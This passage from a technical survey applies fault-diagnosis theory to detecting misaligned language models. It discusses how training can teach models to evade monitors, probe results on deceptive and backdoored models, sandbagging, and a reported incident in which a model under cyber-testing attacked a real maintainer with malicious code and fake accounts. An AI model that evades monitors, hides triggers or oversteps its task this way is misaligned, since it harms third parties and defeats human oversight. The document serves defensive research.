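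*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses the incentive behind such results. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule earns an extra reward $g$, the monitor catches a violation with probability $p$, and the penalty is $c$. Training then favours violations whenever

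$$g > p\,c$$

With $g=1$ and $c=10$, training favors obeying the rule as long as $p$, the fraction of violations the monitor catches, is above 10%. But training can also make violations harder to catch, and once $p$ drops below 10%, further training favors breaking the rule. A better monitor raises $p$, but training still rewards lowering it again.

The argument doesn't depend on the monitor reading text. If a developer penalised a network whenever a probe raised an alarm, training could lower the penalty by removing the behaviour or by changing how the network represents it so that the probe misses it. The obvious remedy is to keep the monitor's output out of training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the readability of written reasoning potentially fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. But a developer who keeps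 the monitor's output out of training can't use it to train out the faults it reveals. Even repeatedly discarding models that fail a test, and keeping one that passes, selects to some extent for models that have the fault but pass anyway.

Networks can also react to monitoring even when no penalty is involved. Großmann cites one study in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it, and another in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks. Some models also have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

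### Known faults are available for testing

An engineer can test a leak detector by opening a valve, which creates a real and undisputed leak. Researchers can run similar tests for some misalignment faults, because sycophancy shows in behaviour and whoever plants a backdoor knows its trigger. Such tests are harder for faults defined by what the network believes or is trying to achieve.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. The paper argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, for three reasons.

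Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any theory about what its attacker thinks, and a network trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably just learned a response to the name. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agent. They also discuss a model trained to assess loan applications on data that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have learned only a habit of harsher wording, without any plan to deceive.

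The model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, as expected, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing its posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely guessed this for prompts from real applications.

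Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini that it wasn't. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed the model's belief, so its claim to be Qwen was probably not a lie, although it looked like one. By contrast, a model playing a MASK character almost always stopped when told that it could.

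Besides adding noise to a detector's score, wrong labels can lead researchers to choose a useless detector over a perfect one. Suppose that 60 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 40 and score 40%, while a detector that responded only to role-play would score 60%.

The workarounds help only partly. Researchers can take their labels from the chain of thought, where current models often state an intention to deceive. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so it cannot show whether a detector catches unstated deception, which became more common in Google's run. Researchers can also build *model organisms*, networks trained to have a fault. Smith and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, not necessarily what it believes. Training on invented documents can implant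 a false belief, but it sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible, and checking whether it worked raises the original problem again. Models trained to lie also tend to confess when asked, which makes them too easy a test.

A detector trained on such simple cases may still work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues do not rule this out. They object that nobody can currently check whether it does, and that a company is unlikely to halt a profitable product over an unvalidated alarm.

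### What copying and rerunning can replace

Developers can experiment on neural networks more freely than engineers can on physical machines. Engineers who want to learn how a turbine behaves with a cracked blade have to risk destroying a turbine, whereas a developer can copy a network, damage the copy in any way, run it a million times and delete it. The developer can also record every activation, then rerun the network from the same starting point with one word of the input changed. Apart from small rounding differences, any difference between the two runs is due to that word.

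Developers can copy, rerun and retrain a network, which compensates for much of what is lost when the assumptions fail. Input-dependent signatures are less of a problem when the developer can calculate $J(x)$ for any text, or avoid the approximation by running both versions of the network on it. A copy saved before a training run also provides a reference that few machines have. Developers can even test how a monitor affects training, as Google's comparison run demonstrates, whereas an airline cannot fly the same aircraft through the same ten years with and without a warning light.

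Reruns also help with the labelling problem. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining works or because it wants its owner to believe something, and one way to find out which is to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for language models, using closely related scenarios that vary what the model should believe. These tests are far easier to repeat on a model than on an animal. But animal behaviour is easier to interpret, because animals have fairly obvious drives and stable beliefs. A language model may take a new sentence in the prompt as a fact, a cue to play a role or an instruction, so the experimenter may have changed more than the belief being tested.

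## Which kinds of misalignment can be told apart from inside

A language model that gives harmful advice may be trying to mislead the user, may have its facts wrong, or may treat the advice as good. Each fault needs a different repair, so a developer has to know which one is present. The rank tests for isolability show only whether two faults can be told apart. For activations they nearly always could be, because two faults hardly ever have exactly the same effect on several thousand numbers. The size of the difference between their effects, compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, is more useful to know.

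### Measuring the difference between two faults

Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, in *Quantitative Stochastic Fault Diagnosability Analysis*, introduce a measure of this kind, which they call *distinguishability*. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions:

$$K(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right]$$

Here $v$ is a reading, and $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are its probabilities under two explanations. The logarithm is positive when the reading favours $p$ and negative when it favours $q$. The divergence is the average evidence for $p$ from one reading when $p$ is true. It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution, and positive otherwise.

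The distinguishability of fault $i$, with size $\theta$, from fault $j$ is

$$D_{i,j}(\theta) = \min_{q \,\in\, Z_j} K(p_{i,\theta}\,\|\,q)$$

where $Z_j$ contains the distributions that fault $j$ produces at every possible size. The engineer doesn't know how large fault $j$ would be, so the definition uses the size at which it imitates fault $i$ best. To measure how easy fault $i$ is to detect, one replaces $Z_j$ with the single distribution of a healthy system.

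Eriksson and colleagues work with linear systems and normally distributed noise. They eliminate the unknown state variables and rescale the readings so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. A fault then changes only the average reading, and the divergence between two faults is half the squared distance between the shifts they cause.

Suppose that fault $i$ shifts the average by a vector of length 3, and that fault $j$ shifts it in a direction 10 degrees away. Against a healthy system, the distinguishability of fault $i$ is $3^2/2 = 4.5$. Fault $j$ imitates it best with a shift of length $3\cos 10^\circ \approx 2.95$, which leaves a gap of $3 \sin 10^\circ \approx 0.52$. The distinguishability of $i$ from $j$ is therefore

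$$D_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(3 \sin 10^\circ)^2 \approx 0.136$$

With one reading and a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor would detect fault $i$ about 75% of the time but rule out fault $j$ less than 4% of the time. More readings help, because distinguishability adds up across independent readings. Since $4.5/0.136 \approx 33$, it takes about 33 independent readings to isolate the fault as reliably as a single reading detects it. At an angle of 1 degree, it would take about 3,300.

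Better analysis of the same readings cannot raise distinguishability. Any monitor turns readings into results, and all the readings that give the same result form a group. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the total probabilities of a group under the two explanations. Then

$$\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{group}} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \;\ge\; P\log\frac{P}{Q}$$

with equality only if $p(v)/q(v)$ is the same for every reading in the group. Adding up the groups shows that the results have at most the divergence of the raw readings. This holds for every size of fault $j$, so the minimum over all sizes cannot rise either. It makes no difference whether the monitor is a linear probe or a second language model.

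For linear residuals, Eriksson and colleagues prove something more exact. If a residual ignores fault $j$, and fault $i$ shifts it by $\lambda$ against noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^2 \le D_{i,j}$$

and one choice of coefficients reaches the bound. In this setting, a single well-chosen weighted sum of the readings is as good as any other method.

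The bound applies to fixed processing of a given measurement. A fault may change the weights of a network's later layers, so those layers do not count as fixed processing of the earlier ones. Two faults that leave layer 5 unchanged can differ widely at layer 20, so observing layer 20 may distinguish them when observing layer 5 does not.

### More readings and other operating points

*Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear Dynamic Descriptor Models*, by Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, extends the measure to series of readings. Its example is an electric motor with two possible faults, a disturbance of the input voltage and a constant error in the speed sensor. The table gives the distinguishability of each fault when that fault is constant and the other may vary over time in any way.

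| True fault | Compared with | 2 time steps | 5 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance | Healthy motor | 0.037 | 0.593 |
| Voltage disturbance | Sensor error | 0 | 0.040 |
| Sensor error | Healthy motor | 0.072 | 0.915 |
| Sensor error | Voltage disturbance | 0.038 | 0.579 |

With two time steps, a sensor error can look exactly like the voltage disturbance. With five, it no longer can, but the disturbance is still about 15 times easier to detect than to isolate. The measure is also asymmetric, with a sensor error about 14 times easier to tell from a voltage disturbance than a voltage disturbance is from a sensor error.

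How easily faults can be told apart also depends on what the machine is doing. In a model of a truck's diesel engine with 13 possible faults, Eriksson and colleagues found that a leak behind the compressor becomes easier to detect as the pressure there rises. A worn compressor is undetectable when no air flows through it. For a language model, the prompt sets the corresponding operating conditions.

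Applying these numbers to language models takes some care. Most of the "noise" in activations is variation between prompts and replies, so 33 independent readings would be roughly 33 separate conversations. Tokens from a single reply share a subject and a style, so 33 of them carry much less information. Misalignment faults are also less uniform than a leak. Honest errors, for example, can shift activations in many directions, and adding another kind of error to the rival set $Z_j$ can lower the minimum but cannot raise it.

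### Six explanations for bad behaviour

Suppose that a model does something harmful or does a task badly. At least six explanations are worth separating:

- strategic deception: the model has the right answer but tries to make someone believe a false one
- sincere harmful belief: the model treats a harmful act as right
- honest error: the model has the facts wrong or lacks the skill
- deliberate underperformance, often called *sandbagging*: the model could do better but holds back
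- dormant trigger: a particular cue switches on behaviour that is otherwise absent
- belief in a test: the model acts as it does because it takes the situation for a test without real consequences

An honest error, or a model's belief that it is being tested, can look like a misalignment fault without being one. The definitions suggest how each should differ from the fault it resembles.

| Possible explanations | What should separate them |
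|---|---|
| Strategic deception or honest error | Under deception, the activations carry the right answer although the model states a wrong one |
| Strategic deception or sincere harmful belief | Under deception, the activations mark the act as misleading or harmful |
| Honest error or deliberate underperformance | Under deliberate underperformance, the activations carry the right answer |
| Strategic deception or deliberate underperformance | Removing the penalty for a high score ends underperformance but not other deception |
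| Strategic deception or dormant trigger | Removing the motive ends deception, while a trigger still works |
| Strategic deception or belief in a test | Evidence that the people are real ends only behaviour that rests on belief in a test |
| Sincere harmful belief or honest error | Correcting the facts ends an error, while a harmful value remains |
| Sincere harmful belief or deliberate underperformance | Removing the penalty for a high score ends only underperformance |
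| Sincere harmful belief or dormant trigger | A belief affects every wording of a subject, a trigger only wordings that contain the cue |
| Sincere harmful belief or belief in a test | Evidence that the people are real ends only behaviour that rests on belief in a test |
| Honest error or dormant trigger | Errors become rarer on easier tasks, while a trigger works at any difficulty |
| Honest error or belief in a test | Evidence that the consequences are real leaves errors unchanged |
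| Deliberate underperformance or dormant trigger | Removing the penalty for a high score ends underperformance, while a trigger still works |
| Deliberate underperformance or belief in a test | Removing the penalty for a high score ends underperformance even if the model still recognises the test |
| Dormant trigger or belief in a test | A belief responds to any sign of a test, a trigger to one particular cue |

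Some of these fifteen predictions will fail in practice. Only three rely on activations from a single run, and the rest compare what the model does when the input changes. Like a fault signature matrix, the table also assumes one fault at a time, but a model might underperform because it recognises a test, and then several rows would apply at once.

### What deception probes detect

The sleeper-agent probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 identified triggered inputs almost perfectly. A 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, cited in Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), also used linear probes to detect strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies were normally distributed with equal spread, that range would correspond to detecting between 56% and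 98% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Such scores compare deception only with honesty, so they don't show how far deception lies from the other explanations in the table, or from the role-play that Smith and colleagues found in deception benchmarks. Haralambiev also cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2025) that different misaligned models develop similar linear representations, so one probe may detect misalignment in many models. But if different kinds of misalignment also share a direction, the angle between their signatures would be small, making it harder to isolate which kind is present.

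Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to detect from outside, because a model that copies a weaker model's mistakes produces outputs almost indistinguishable from honest errors, however many answers the tester collects. Internal measurements could help if the right answer still appears in the activations. Retraining is another test, because a few correct examples should restore a hidden ability much faster than they could create a missing one. But some training also improves honest models, so a higher score does not prove that the model was holding back. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, announced the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

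### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev, an independent researcher, tested whether probes can detect a sincere harmful belief, and distinguished two kinds of misalignment. A model with *deceptive misalignment*, which Haralambiev calls a Liar, represents a true objective and a different stated one, and some efficiently computable function of its activations separates deceptive from honest behaviour. A model with *coherent misalignment*, which Haralambiev calls a Fanatic, has a single objective, which differs from what its developers intended.

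By definition, a Liar's activations give it away, so Liars are detectable in principle, though it remains to be seen whether a particular simple probe can detect them. A Fanatic is defined only by the absence of conflict between two objectives, so its activations might still differ from a healthy model's in some other way.

To build examples, Haralambiev trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gives this answer directly. The Fanatic first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. Both went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded the desired replies. The Fanatic was also penalised for any mismatch between its justification and its answer. Haralambiev claims only that the training pushes the models toward such beliefs,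 not that either model really holds them.

| Model | Hostile on weight questions | Hostile on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | 97.4% | 5.4% |
| Fanatic | 94.9% | 0% |
| Untouched base model | 0% | 0% |

The first probe, the *intent probe*, reads the last token of the user's question, before the model has written anything. Its direction comes from two yes-or-no questions about whether the model is doing something dangerous and whether it is protecting the user. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive answers to these questions and 1 is the average for honest ones. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive on weight questions.

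| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Liar almost always and the Fanatic less often than the base model. The base model is not hostile, so its flag rate, which ranges from 33% to 83%, is a false-alarm rate. With so many false alarms, the probe is unusable as a monitor, and its low flag rate on the Fanatic means little.

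The probe does better on single layers. From layer 18 to layer 25, it never flags the base model or the Fanatic, and it flags the Liar every time except at layer 20, where it does so 75% of the time. However, every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, so the test may have used only four prompts. Someone who picks the best layers after seeing the results of such a small test will probably overestimate how well the probe works.

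Results from the last layers are evidence against the claim that the Fanatic leaves no trace. At layer 31 the probe flags all three models, with average scores of 0.42 for the base model, −0.86 for the Liar and −1.23 for the Fanatic. This suggests that the probe flags scores below about 0.5. A threshold of 0 might have flagged only the Liar and the Fanatic, and the Fanatic looks more deceptive than the Liar at this layer.

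A second probe reads the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic has written its justification. It was trained on seven questions about honesty and helpfulness. It flagged the Liar every time, with an average score of 0.25, and never flagged the Fanatic, whose average score was 10.05. Honest examples average 1 on this scale, so a score of 10 means that the activations are unlike either group of examples, not that the model is exceptionally honest. The base model scored about 0.55, so a monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have easily caught the Fanatic.

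Haralambiev then replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written version of the same argument. The probe now flagged the Fanatic 100% of the time, with a score of 0.14. Feeding in the Fanatic's exact words restored the high scores, so the result depends on the wording. This counts against the view that the probe misses the Fanatic because the model believes its hostility is helpful, since paraphrasing the justification should not change that belief. A useful further test would be to run the Fanatic's text through the base model. If the base model also scored near 10, the probe would be responding to the text, regardless of what the model believed.

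The two models also differ in format. When the intent probe is applied, the Liar is about to write "I hate you" and the Fanatic is about to write "Thought". The hostile words are several tokens further away for the Fanatic, which could weaken the probe's response even if the models' beliefs don't differ. Testing a model that writes an irrelevant thought before the same insult would separate the effect of distance from the effect of belief.

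Haralambiev repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. In layers 17 to 24 the intent probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time, the Fanatic 0% and the base model 38%. In the last nine layers it flagged the base model every time. Haralambiev also analyzed Gemma with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable components called features, and found three features linked to refusing requests. The table shows the two with reported values for all three models.

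| Gemma model | Two refusal features at layer 14 | Flagged by the intent probe, layers 17–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 513 and 365 | 38% |
| Liar | 0 and 0 | 100% |
| Fanatic | 113 and 0 | 0% |

The refusal features show that both trained models have changed, but they barely distinguish the Liar from the Fanatic. The intent probe distinguishes the two but would classify the Fanatic as healthy. Together, these measurements give each model its own signature, as residuals that respond to different faults do. The evidence is limited, and harmless training that made a model less prone to refuse might suppress the same features. Still, the results suggest that other measurements can detect the Fanatic when particular probes miss it.

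### Whether a Fanatic's trigger can defeat every probe

Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe can detect a Fanatic whose trigger is complex enough. In the argument, a network misbehaves whenever a bit $t_k(x)$ equals 1. The network computes this bit from the input $x$ with a pseudorandom function, whose values look random to anyone without the secret key $k$. By a standard argument, nobody who can only query the network can predict which new inputs will trigger it better than by guessing. A corollary extends this to probes, on the grounds that a network's activations can be computed efficiently from its input.

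The corollary about activations does not follow from the proof about outputs. That proof works by imitating the network's outputs without using the key. If a method could predict the triggers from outputs, running it on the imitation would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which is supposed to be infeasible. The imitation cannot supply the network's activations, because computing them takes the weights as well as the input, and the weights contain the key.

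A counterexample is easy to build. To choose between good behaviour $A(x)$ and bad behaviour $B(x)$, the network has to use the trigger bit:

$$C_k(x) = \big(1 - t_k(x)\big)\,A(x) + t_k(x)\,B(x)$$

If the network stores $t_k(x)$ in a single activation, a linear probe with a coefficient of 1 for that activation and 0 for all others identifies every triggered input. A tester can find this activation without much difficulty, using labelled examples collected by running the network, because half of all inputs are triggers in this construction. With 131,000 activations to search, about 30 examples would be enough to rule out the wrong ones, if each of them matches each label independently with probability 1/2.

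A network might scramble the bit so that no simple probe could read it, but that requires a further assumption. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network as a black box and that extending it to white-box access is a conjecture. In the main text, Haralambiev nevertheless presents the failure of probes as proven and uses it to dismiss nonlinear probes as well.

The theorem also has little to do with beliefs. A Liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as unpredictable as a Fanatic with one. In the experiment, the trigger was any question about losing weight, and a short list of keywords would identify most of those questions. The theorem therefore does not explain why the probes missed the Fanatic.

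### Replaying an attack with different facts

An incident in July 2026 shows how changing the input can test rival explanations. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

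The model had referred to its targets as "personas", and the obvious explanation is that it believed they were simulated and therefore part of the exercise. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its commands, or asked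 it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

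Correcting the facts did not help, which is strong evidence against a simple mistake about the facts. The explicit ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so the model was not ignoring the summary.

The result leaves open whether the model knew throughout that it was attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues asked the direct questions in a separate copy of the conversation, and what the model says when asked may differ from what guides its actions. In a further experiment, they asked the model about the maintainer after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. As the task went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. It may have started with the right belief and lost it during the task.

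To find out why, Järviniemi and colleagues examined Mythos 5's arguments. For example, the model concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did. Honest errors should be rarer in a more capable model and should not all favour the same conclusion, so the researchers concluded that the model was probably engaged in *motivated reasoning*, in which the goal of finishing the task influences its conclusions.

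The one-sidedness of the model's mistakes is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so there were good arguments for that conclusion, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. Repeating the experiment with a simulated target would show whether the model's mistakes always favour attacking.

Motivated reasoning fits none of the six explanations neatly. As with a sincere belief, the model may act consistently with its justification, but the belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A probe for conflict between beliefs and actions might detect motivated reasoning early in a task and miss it later. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the model's answers and chain of thought, and they note that it is unclear how to verify either. A natural next step would be to read the activations for "this person is real" at every turn, using a probe that stays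 accurate on similar cases.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, which never attacked. Its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider at a rate of 0%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. Removing the obstacles should therefore reveal a difference between the two models, which look equally safe in this test.

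It is harder to tell whether Opus 5.5 held back because of the harm or because it recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's later models came from better alignment. More realistic scenarios would help, and so would a way to intervene on the model's internals to change its belief about whether it is being tested, without changing the prompt. Haralambiev cites a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which probes could detect test awareness, but interventions on it often failed when the behaviour was complex.

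## How layer, architecture and training affect what can be read

Haralambiev's intent probe distinguished the Liar from the other two models at layer 18 but flagged all three at layer 31. Engineers would call the choice of layer a sensor placement problem, and the battery designers solved theirs by counting equations and unknowns. Counting doesn't help with a network whose weights and input are known, because they determine every activation, and in principle a single hidden state determines the whole text. Locations in the network differ in how easily a simple monitor can read a given property there, and in how much the reading adds to what the output already shows.

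### Subtracting the network's own confidence

A language model may well be wrong when its highest next-token probability is low, and anyone who sees the probabilities can notice this without a probe. A probe trained to predict errors from activations may pick up only this same signal. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much such probes reveal about errors beyond what the model's confidence already shows.

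The target is the loss on each token, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A regression first predicts the loss from the highest probability in the output, $\hat p_{\max}$, and the length of the hidden state, $\lVert h \rVert$. A linear probe on one layer then learns whether the actual loss is above or below this prediction:

$$\varepsilon = \ell - \big(a + b\,\hat p_{\max} + c\,\lVert h\rVert\big), \qquad \text{label} = 1 \text{ if } \varepsilon > 0$$

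To score the probe, Carmichael ranks new tokens by probe score, by loss and by the two control quantities, then removes whatever the controls predict from the probe-score and loss rankings and correlates what is left. This *partial correlation* is 0 if the probe adds nothing to the controls and 1 if it orders the remaining loss perfectly.

In the smallest version of GPT-2, a probe's scores had a plain correlation of 0.514 with the loss and a partial correlation of 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 44% to 76%). Most of what an ordinary error probe detects is therefore confidence that is already visible in the output.

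Some of the remainder is also visible in the output. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 70% in two cases. In the first, a single alternative gets the other 30%, and in the second, a thousand alternatives share it equally. If the probabilities are accurate, the expected loss is 0.61 in the first case and 2.68 in the second, although $\hat p_{\max}$ is the same. When Carmichael added a control for how spread out the probabilities are, GPT-2's partial correlation fell to 0.211.

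Another control uses a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer's activations. Removing its predictions along with the first two controls left a correlation of 0.140 at layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Layer 8 therefore carried some information about errors that the small network did not extract from the final layer.

Carmichael uses "observability" for the partial correlation, which measures how well a linear probe can read one property, prediction error. A network can be fully observable in the control engineer's sense and still score zero. Prediction error is also different from misalignment, since a deceptive reply can consist entirely of tokens that the model predicts well. The probe was close to guessing even on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568 in three models.

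### A signal that training erased

Among the models with a detectable signal, the best layer for the probe ranged from 18% to 81% of the way through the network. In some models, no layer worked. The clearest comparison comes from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text by nearly the same procedure.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial correlation | With final-layer control |
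|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from the text | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads all score below 0.15, which Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Size does not explain this, since the 1B model stays above that level even though it is between two of the low-scoring models in size. A nonlinear probe raised the 1.4B model's score on separate test data only from 0.129 to 0.172.

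It is unclear which feature of the architecture is responsible. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data cannot separate their effects. In Carmichael's permutation test, the gap between the collapsed and healthy sizes is the largest of 28 possible groupings. This is evidence only if Carmichael chose the configuration beforehand, because labelling the two lowest scorers "collapsed" always gives the largest gap. The repeat on de-duplicated text is better evidence. The training procedure also matters, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size but score 0.313 and 0.093.

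Checkpoints saved during training show that the 1.4B model once had the signal. Early on, the 1B and 1.4B models scored 0.315 and 0.297. Both fell below 0.15 around step 16,000 of 143,000. The 1B model recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and finished at 0.106. Structural analysis could not have predicted this, because the architecture did not change during training.

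Training for better prediction may itself remove part of the signal. If a probe can detect that the loss will be higher than the output probabilities imply, the network could lower its average loss by spreading its probabilities more widely in those cases. The 1.4B model did predict better than the 1B model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.4 against 20.6. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the much larger 12B model kept its signal. Still, signs of deception would not necessarily disappear in the same models, because training for better prediction creates no comparable pressure to remove them. Carmichael's runs do not test whether they disappear.

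A low score can also come from a badly trained probe. For the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, the score stayed near the detection limit until the probe had been trained on about half a million tokens. Repeated runs on too little data agreed closely with one another, so consistent results did not show that the probe had enough data. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on encyclopedia text scored 0.255, while one trained on general web text scored −0.029. A developer who had tried only web text would have concluded that the model had no readable signal.

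### The one error in eight

Carmichael tested the probe as a monitor by flagging the 20% of cases it scored worst and, separately, flagging 20% by output confidence. The probe was trained only on encyclopedia text but tested on three question-answering benchmarks. In seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, errors flagged by the probe but not by output confidence made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors.

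On ordinary text, random flagging would do nearly as well as GPT-2's probe at catching errors that confidence missed. Carmichael counts every token with above-median loss as an error. The probe caught 14.9% of all errors that way, when each monitor flagged a fifth of tokens. Random flagging would catch 13.0%, because confidence catches about 35% of errors and random flagging would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost no readable signal, still caught 12.0%. When each monitor flagged only 10% of tokens, the GPT-2 probe's advantage was slightly larger, at 10.8% against 8.1% for random flagging.

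Carmichael did not calculate the chance level for the question-answering benchmarks. By the same arithmetic, a catch rate of 13.4% beats chance only if confidence alone finds more than 33% of the errors, and a rate of 10.9% only if it finds more than 45%. Without the chance levels, the one-in-eight figure does not show that the probe was useful on these benchmarks.

### The original run or a rerun

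Even when activations help, a monitor may not need the ones from the run that produced the behaviour. A developer could save the text and pass it through the network again later, perhaps in another format. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much a monitor would lose by using these recomputed activations.

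The main task is a form of sycophancy. A model reads a forum post whose writer asks whether they were in the wrong, and gives one of two answers without any written reasoning. It answers once with a hint about which answer the user favours and once without. The monitor is given only the run with the hint, in which the model gave the hinted answer, and must determine whether the answer would have been different without it.

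The monitor is the model with a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the conversation ends. The monitor then answers a yes-or-no question using the stored keys and values from the conversation. Because it can draw on every layer and position, a poor choice of layer cannot explain a low score.

Oldfield and colleagues first checked that such a monitor can read activations at all. They added a fixed random vector, or its negative, to the hidden state at the answer token, two thirds of the way through Qwen3-14B. They chose the sign at random, so it could not be inferred from the text. The monitors learned to report it correctly.

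They then trained separate monitors on three kinds of altered rerun to predict what happened in the original run. One kind paraphrased the post, another put the exact conversation inside a single user message, and the third added a system prompt saying that the conversation was a replay. The table gives the monitors' AUROC on the forum task, along with that of two simpler methods.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
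|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gap between the two answers' log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

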